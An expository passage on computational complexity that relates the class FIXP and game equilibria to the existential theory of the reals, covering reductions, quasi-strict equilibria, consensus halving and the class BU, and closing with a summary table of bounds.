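This approach does not extend to all games with exponentially many strategies. In a *polytope game*, linear inequalities describe each player's possible strategies, and the corners of the resulting region are the pure strategies. Zhang and colleagues prove that finding a proper equilibrium of such a game is NP-hard even for two players, although finding a Nash equilibrium is no harder than in games with successive moves.

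## How is FIXP related to the existential theory of the reals?

Deciding whether a circuit has a fixed point with a given property is in ∃R, the class of decision problems that reduce to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. For many properties, deciding whether a game with three or more players has an equilibrium with that property is ∃R-complete. Finding a fixed point with no further condition is probably easier, because one always exists.

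### Polynomial systems with real solutions

An instance of the *existential theory of the reals* consists of polynomial equations and inequalities with rational coefficients, joined by "and", "or" and "not". The question is whether any real numbers satisfy it. For example, the only solutions of

x² + y² = 1 and xy ≥ ½

are x = y = √½ and x = y = −√½. If we replace ½ by 0.51, there is no solution, because 2xy is never larger than x² + y².

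*Fixed Points, Nash Equilibria, and the Existential Theory of the Reals* (Schaefer and Štefankovič, 2017) defined ∃R and showed that many variants of the problem lead to the same class. One variant allows only a single polynomial equation. To reduce to it, we can use a new variable z to replace x ≤ y with y − x = z² and x < y with (y − x)z² = 1. We can then replace "f = 0 and g = 0" with f² + g² = 0, and "f = 0 or g = 0" with fg = 0. With enough extra variables, the final polynomial has degree at most 4. Deciding whether such a polynomial has a real root is therefore ∃R-complete, whereas a polynomial-time algorithm exists for degree 3 or less.

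∃R contains NP, because polynomials can express logic. The equation x(1 − x) = 0 forces x to be 0 or 1, and (1 − x)·y·(1 − z) = 0 then means "x or not y or z". In the other direction, Alfred Tarski proved in 1948 that an algorithm can decide the whole theory, and John Canny proved in 1988 that a polynomial amount of memory is enough for the existential part. Together, these results give

NP ⊆ ∃R ⊆ PSPACE.

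The upper bound on ∃R improved in 2026. Hansen and Nie cite an October preprint from OpenAI that places ∃R in the counting hierarchy, a subclass of PSPACE already known to contain PosSLP. The title of Meiburg's September paper on PosSLP states the same result.

Irrational solutions are not what makes these systems hard. Schaefer and Štefankovič prove that ∃R stays the same even if every constraint is a strict inequality. A system of strict inequalities that has a solution also has a rational one, because we can move any solution slightly without violating a constraint. Their proof replaces the equation g(x) = 0 with

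−δ < g(x) < δ,

and requires x to lie in a large box. If g has no root in the box, its absolute value has a positive minimum there, and a doubly exponentially small δ is below this minimum. The system can define such a δ with a short list of inequalities that imitate repeated squaring.

However, the rational solutions may be too long to serve as the short proofs that NP requires. For example, if x₁, …, x₅₀ are positive and satisfy x₁ < ½, x₂ < x₁², and so on up to x₅₀ < x₄₉², then x₅₀ is smaller than 2^(−2^49), so any rational value for it has a denominator more than 2^49 bits long.

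### From gates to polynomial constraints

Etessami and Yannakakis translate fixed-point problems into polynomial systems by introducing one variable for each gate:

| Gate | Constraints |
|---|---|
| z = x + y, x − y or x · y | the same equation |
| z = x ÷ y | zy = x |
| z = max(x, y) | z ≥ x, z ≥ y, (z − x)(z − y) = 0 |
| z = min(x, y) | z ≤ x, z ≤ y, (z − x)(z − y) = 0 |
| z = k-th root of x | z^k = x, and z ≥ 0 if k is even |

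A max gate z = max(x, y) is encoded by z ≥ x, z ≥ y and (z − x)(z − y) = 0. The inequalities make z at least as large as both inputs, and the equation makes it equal to one of them. The system also includes the inequalities that define the domain and equations that set each output of the circuit equal to the corresponding input.

For F(x) = x/2 + 1/x on the interval [1, 2], the system is

1 ≤ x ≤ 2, 2a = x, bx = 1, a + b = x,

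and its only solution has x = √2. If we add the constraint x ≥ 1.4, the system still has a solution. If we add x ≥ 1.5, it does not.

The extra variables keep the system short, just as extra coordinates made it possible to define FIXP with formulas.

Deciding whether a fixed point with x₁ ≥ r exists is therefore in ∃R. Etessami and Yannakakis use such questions to solve all three discrete versions of FIXP in PSPACE.

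For FIXPd, it is enough to ask whether some fixed point has x₁ ≥ r. If one does, "yes" is correct for that fixed point. If none does, "no" is correct for all of them.

Binary search works for FIXPa. If the domain is a unit cube, we first ask whether some fixed point has x₁ between 0 and ½. If not, there is one with x₁ between ½ and 1. We keep halving the interval until it is shorter than ε, then do the same for the other coordinates. This takes about n · log₂(1/ε) questions for n coordinates.

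The search has to keep the constraints on earlier coordinates when it moves on to the next. For example, the function that sends (x, y) to (y, x²) has the fixed points (0, 0) and (1, 1). If we searched for each coordinate separately, we could end up near (0, 1), which is not close to either fixed point.

For FIXPpc, the search uses intervals such as 0 ≤ x₁ < ½ and ½ ≤ x₁ < 1, so each answer determines one bit. Etessami and Yannakakis point out that the same method can approximate a particular solution, such as one with the largest first coordinate.

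The new bound on ∃R also places all three discrete versions of FIXP in the counting hierarchy. If P were equal to PP, the hierarchy would collapse to P, and strong approximation could be solved in polynomial time. An unconditional proof that strong approximation is outside PPAD would therefore separate P from PP as well as from PSPACE.

### Any equilibrium or a special one?

We can also write down the equilibria of a game directly, without using Nash's function. Garg, Mehta and colleagues (2014), in *Leontief Exchange Markets Can Solve Multivariate Polynomial Equations*, use the following system for three-player games. For each pure strategy s of a player, let z_s be its probability and u_s its expected payoff, and require

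u_s + β_s = v, z_s · β_s = 0, β_s ≥ 0.

Here v is the player's best available payoff and β_s is how far s falls short of it. The second equation allows the player to use s only if the shortfall is zero. Each player's probabilities must also be non-negative and add up to 1.

Nash's theorem guarantees that this system has a solution, but it may not have one if we add a condition. In the three-player game with √13, player 3 plays A with probability (√13 − 3)/2 ≈ 0.3028 in the only equilibrium. The system therefore still has a solution if we require this probability to be at least 0.3, but not if we require it to be at most 0.3.

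For two players, deciding whether some equilibrium satisfies a given bound is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because the supports of such an equilibrium are a short proof that it exists.

With three or more players, even if we know the supports, we still have to solve a system of polynomial equations. The question is in ∃R and is as hard as any problem in that class.

### A function with one easy fixed point

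Schaefer and Štefankovič first prove that a fixed-point problem is ∃R-complete. The input consists of polynomials that together map the cube [−1, 1]^n into itself, and the problem is to decide whether this map has a fixed point with every coordinate between −½ and ½. If n is fixed, the problem is in P.

For functions given by circuits, a simpler version of their argument is enough. Given a polynomial g that is never negative, we want to know whether it has a root. We can write each unknown as the difference of two non-negative numbers, so we need only look for roots with non-negative coordinates.

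Schaefer and Štefankovič prove that a polynomial in n unknowns with a description of length L either has no root or has one within distance 2^(L^(8n)) of the origin. Choose R to be at least twice this bound for g. R is enormous, but a circuit can compute it by squaring 2 about 8n · log₂ L times. Now define a function on the unit cube by

F_i(x) = min(1, x_i + g(Rx)) for every coordinate i.

If g(Rx) = 0, F leaves x unchanged. If g(Rx) is positive, F raises every coordinate below 1, so x is a fixed point only if it is the corner (1, …, 1). The corner is a fixed point whatever g is. So F has a fixed point with x₁ ≤ ½ exactly when g has a root.

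For example, let g(x) = (x² − 2)² and R = 4. Then

F(x) = min(1, x + (16x² − 2)²),

which has the fixed points 1 and √2/4 ≈ 0.354. If g(x) = x² + 1 instead, F is equal to 1 everywhere, and 1 is the only fixed point.

Finding *some* fixed point of F is trivial, because (1, …, 1) is one. The FIXPd problem is just as easy, because "yes" is always a correct answer to whether x₁ ≥ ½. But deciding whether F has a fixed point with x₁ ≤ ½ is ∃R-hard.

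To get the result for polynomials, Schaefer and Štefankovič also have to remove the min gates, along with any divisions and roots. They give each gate its own variable and measure by how much these variables violate the gate equations. Let E be a scaled sum of the squared errors. One more variable y has the fixed-point equation

y = 1 − (1 − y)(1 − E),

which simplifies to (1 − y)E = 0. Either there are no errors, or y = 1. They choose the other polynomials so that y = 1 forces all the original coordinates to be 1 as well. This may add a fixed point, but not one in the smaller cube.

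### From fixed points to games and markets

Etessami and Yannakakis's reduction from circuits to three-player games carries these results over to equilibria. Schaefer and Štefankovič conclude that deciding whether a three-player game has an equilibrium in a given box is ∃R-complete, even if the box is centred at the origin. The conditions apply to the probabilities that represent the fixed point. The reduction divides the fixed point's coordinates by a known number N, so a bound of ½ on the coordinates becomes a bound of 1/(2N) on the probabilities.

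With the function F above, a condition on one probability is enough. The reduction described earlier divides by 10N, where N is the number of gates, so the question becomes whether, in some equilibrium, player 1 plays a certain strategy with probability at most 1/(20N).

Garg and colleagues use polynomial systems to study markets in which buyers want goods in fixed proportions. They represent each unknown by the price of a good, and use small groups of agents to enforce the equations. To make the prices p_a and p_b equal, for instance, they add a special good c, with price p_c, and two agents:

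- Agent 1 owns one unit of b and one of c, and wants a and c in equal amounts.
- Agent 2 owns one unit of a and one of c, and wants b and c in equal amounts.

Agent 1 can afford α = (p_b + p_c)/(p_a + p_c) units of each good it wants, and agent 2 can afford 1/α. Only two units of c exist, so α + 1/α ≤ 2. Then (α − 1)² ≤ 0, so α = 1 and p_a = p_b.

Other groups of agents enforce linear equations and products, so the equilibrium prices of the whole market correspond to the solutions of the polynomial system. A system that describes the equilibria of a three-player game always has a solution, so the market always has an equilibrium. Garg and colleagues used this construction to prove that finding one is FIXP-hard. If the system also limits some of the probabilities, the market may have no equilibrium, and deciding whether it has one is ∃R-complete.

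(Garg and colleagues cite the theorem of Schaefer and Štefankovič with a bound of ½ on every probability, whereas the published proof uses the bound 1/(2N) on some of them. This does not affect the result for markets, since the construction can handle any rational bounds.)

### Other questions about equilibria

Many other existence questions about games are also ∃R-complete. Bilò and Mavronicolas published two catalogues of them, one about the equilibria of multi-player games and one about *symmetric* equilibria, in which all players use the same strategy.

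Berthelsen and Hansen (2020), in *On the Computational Complexity of Decision Problems about Multi-Player Nash Equilibria*, show that such questions remain ∃R-hard for three-player zero-sum games, except where they become trivial. They also prove that the following questions are ∃R-complete for any fixed number of players from three upwards:

- Does the game have a *Pareto optimal* equilibrium, one where no other profile would make a player better off without making another worse off?
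- Does it have a *strong* equilibrium, one where no group of players can all gain by deviating together?
- If the game is symmetric, does it have an equilibrium in which the players do not all use the same strategy?

An earlier paper had claimed that the question about strong equilibria was NP-complete. Berthelsen and Hansen correct this.

They also prove that deciding whether a game has an irrational equilibrium is ∃R-hard, which answers a question of Bilò and Mavronicolas. The usual proof of membership in ∃R does not work here, because polynomial constraints cannot express that a number is irrational. In one variable, such constraints define a finite union of points and intervals, and the set of irrational numbers is not such a union.

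A quasi-strict equilibrium, in which players use all their best responses, always exists in a two-player game but may not exist in a game with three or more players. In November 2026, Hansen and Nie proved that deciding whether one exists is ∃R-complete, even for zero-sum games. Earlier work had shown only that the problem is NP-hard.

Membership in ∃R is straightforward. The system requires each pure strategy to have either positive probability and the best payoff, or zero probability and a payoff strictly below the best.

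The hardness proof starts from a three-player game in which player 1's strategies come in pairs with opposite payoffs, r and −r, so player 1 can always get an expected payoff of at least 0. Players 2 and 3 can hold player 1 to exactly 0 only if their probabilities give each of player 1's strategies an expected payoff of 0, which means the probabilities solve a system of polynomial equations. Hansen had already proved that deciding whether players 2 and 3 can do this is ∃R-hard, even if any solvable system is guaranteed to have a solution in which they use all their strategies.

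Hansen and Nie give each player one extra strategy. They choose the payoffs so that, in every quasi-strict equilibrium, player 1 uses the extra strategy and gets 0 from it. None of player 1's original strategies can then have a payoff above 0, so every pair has a payoff of exactly 0, and the probabilities of players 2 and 3 solve the equations after rescaling. Conversely, any solution in which players 2 and 3 use all their original strategies leads to a quasi-strict equilibrium.

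The requirement to use every best response is essential because this game has an ordinary equilibrium in which player 3 uses only the extra strategy, whether or not the equations have a solution. In a quasi-strict equilibrium, player 3 gets 0 from every strategy and so must use them all.

### Why FIXPd is probably not ∃R-hard

Suppose we could reduce every problem in ∃R to FIXPd. The reduction would turn a polynomial system into a function F and a rational number r, and we could tell whether the system has a solution from any correct answer to "is x₁ ≥ r?", with "yes" meaning that it does.

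An answer in FIXPd only has to be true of one fixed point. If the system has no solution, "yes" must therefore be false of every fixed point, so they all have x₁ < r. For the same reason, if the system has a solution, every fixed point has x₁ ≥ r.

A fixed point with x₁ < r would then prove that the system has no solution. Deciding whether such a fixed point exists is in ∃R, so for every polynomial system there would be another of polynomial length that has a solution exactly when the original has none. ∃R would therefore be *closed under complement*, meaning that swapping "yes" and "no" in any of its problems would give another problem in the class.

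Schaefer and Štefankovič point out this consequence of FIXPd = ∃R and consider it unlikely. They also credit Etessami and Yannakakis with a similar observation about NP. If a FIXPd problem were NP-hard, it would also be coNP-hard, and ∃R would contain coNP.

The argument also rules out reductions that solve several FIXPd problems one after another, unless ∃R is closed under complement. One can prove the final answer by listing all the intermediate answers, each with a fixed point that makes it true. Polynomial constraints can describe all these fixed points at once. Schaefer and Štefankovič cite a theorem of ten Cate, Kolaitis and Othman that problems in ∃R stay in ∃R if we first allow a guess of polynomially many bits, such as this list of answers.

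The same argument applies to strong approximation, except that the proof contains the rational approximations together with fixed points within ε of them. FIXPa is therefore also unlikely to be ∃R-hard.

This is the counterpart of Megiddo's argument that problems in TFNP are unlikely to be NP-hard. Nobody has proved that ∃R is not closed under complement. It would be closed if it equaled PSPACE, but since ∃R lies in the counting hierarchy, PSPACE would then lie there too.

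### Cutting a cake in half

FIXP is part of a larger class of problems that always have solutions. By the *Borsuk–Ulam theorem*, every continuous function f that assigns n real numbers to each point of an n-dimensional sphere has a pair of opposite points x and −x with f(x) = f(−x). For instance, there are always two opposite points on the Earth's surface with the same temperature and air pressure, if both vary continuously.

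Deligkas, Fearnley, Melissourgos and Spirakis introduced the class BU for the problem of finding two opposite points on a sphere where f takes the same value, given an algebraic circuit that computes f. Batziou and colleagues changed the definition to allow reductions that use piecewise-linear functions to recover a solution. SL-reductions would be too weak because solutions always come in opposite pairs, and an SL-reduction would preserve this symmetry.

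*Consensus halving* is a typical problem in BU. Given n people who value different parts of a long cake differently, the task is to cut it in at most n places and sort the pieces into two portions that everyone considers equally valuable. With only one person, who values the first fraction t of the cake at t², the cut must satisfy t² = 1 − t², so t = √½.

A cut that makes two portions almost equal in value may be far from any cut that makes them exactly equal. Batziou and colleagues give an example with one person, who places slightly more than half of the cake's value at the left end and the rest at the right end. Suppose the first 0.5% of the cake has 50.5% of the value and the last 0.5% has 49.5%. The only cut that halves the value exactly is at about 0.495% of the cake's length, but a cut at 90% gives portions worth 50.5% and 49.5%.

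Approximate consensus halving, which asks for portions that differ by at most ε, is complete for PPA, a class that contains PPAD and resembles it but uses undirected graphs. Deligkas and colleagues proved that exact consensus halving is in BU and is FIXP-hard. Batziou and colleagues showed that finding cuts close to an exact solution is complete for BUa, the strong approximation version of BU.

FIXP is contained in BU because Brouwer's theorem follows from the Borsuk–Ulam theorem. Let f map the ball of radius 1 to itself. As in the proof that the shape of the domain does not matter for FIXP, we can extend f to the ball of radius 2 without adding fixed points, and its values still have length at most 1. Now consider the surface of a solid cylinder whose points are pairs (x, t), with x in the larger ball and t between −1 and 1. This surface is a stretched sphere, and the point opposite (x,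 t) is (−x, −t). Define

g(x, t) = x − ((1 + t)/2) · f(x) + ((1 − t)/2) · f(−x).

The function g has opposite values at opposite points. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, it also has the same value at some pair of opposite points, so that value is zero. The zero cannot be on the side of the cylinder, because x has length 2 there and the other two terms have a combined length of at most 1. On the top, where t = 1, g is x − f(x), so x is a fixed point. On the bottom, where t = −1, g is x + f(−x), so −x is a fixed point. In both cases, the i-th coordinate of the fixed point is |x_i + t| − 1, which is a piecewise-linear function of the solution.

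BU has the same ∃R upper bounds as FIXP. To describe a solution by polynomial constraints, we use one copy of the circuit for x and another for −x, require their outputs to be equal, and require the squares of the coordinates of x to add up to 1. If a reduction uses a piecewise-linear function to recover a solution, we add its gates to the system. Deciding whether a solution with a given property exists is therefore in ∃R, and binary search solves the approximation problem.

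Batziou and colleagues also define a class called BBU, which uses a version of the theorem for functions on a ball. BBU contains BU, and the strong approximation versions of the two classes are the same. Polynomial constraints can describe the solutions of BBU problems in the same way.

The complement argument applies to all these classes because it requires only that a solution always exists and that a short polynomial system can describe it. Problems in TFNP also meet both conditions, since polynomial constraints can express the steps of checking a solution.

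### Known relations

The main containments are

PPAD = Linear-FIXP ⊆ FIXP ⊆ BU ⊆ BBU,

PPAD ⊆ PPA ⊆ TFNP,

NP ⊆ ∃R ⊆ counting hierarchy ⊆ PSPACE.

In the table, "with ∃R" means solvable in polynomial time with a subroutine for problems in ∃R. Any problem with this upper bound is also in the counting hierarchy.

| Problem | Upper bound | Hardness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact equilibrium, two players | PPAD | PPAD-complete |
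| ε-equilibrium, two or more players | PPAD | PPAD-complete |
| Exact equilibrium, three or more players | FIXP | FIXP-complete |
| FIXPa and FIXPpc | with ∃R | at least as hard as PPAD, SQRT-SUM and PosSLP |
| FIXPd | ∃R and its complement | at least as hard as SQRT-SUM and PosSLP |
| SQRT-SUM and PosSLP | ∃R and its complement; second level of the counting hierarchy | not known to be harder than P |
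| Consensus halving with error ε | PPA | PPA-complete |
| Exact consensus halving | BU | FIXP-hard |
| Cuts close to an exact consensus halving | BUa; with ∃R | BUa-complete |
| Does an equilibrium satisfy a given bound? Two players | NP | NP-complete |
| The same question for three or more players | ∃R | ∃R-complete |
| Finding a quasi-strict equilibrium, two players | PPAD | PPAD-complete |
| Does a quasi-strict equilibrium exist? Three or more players | ∃R | ∃R-complete |
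| Does a market with fixed-proportion buyers have an equilibrium? | ∃R | ∃R-complete |
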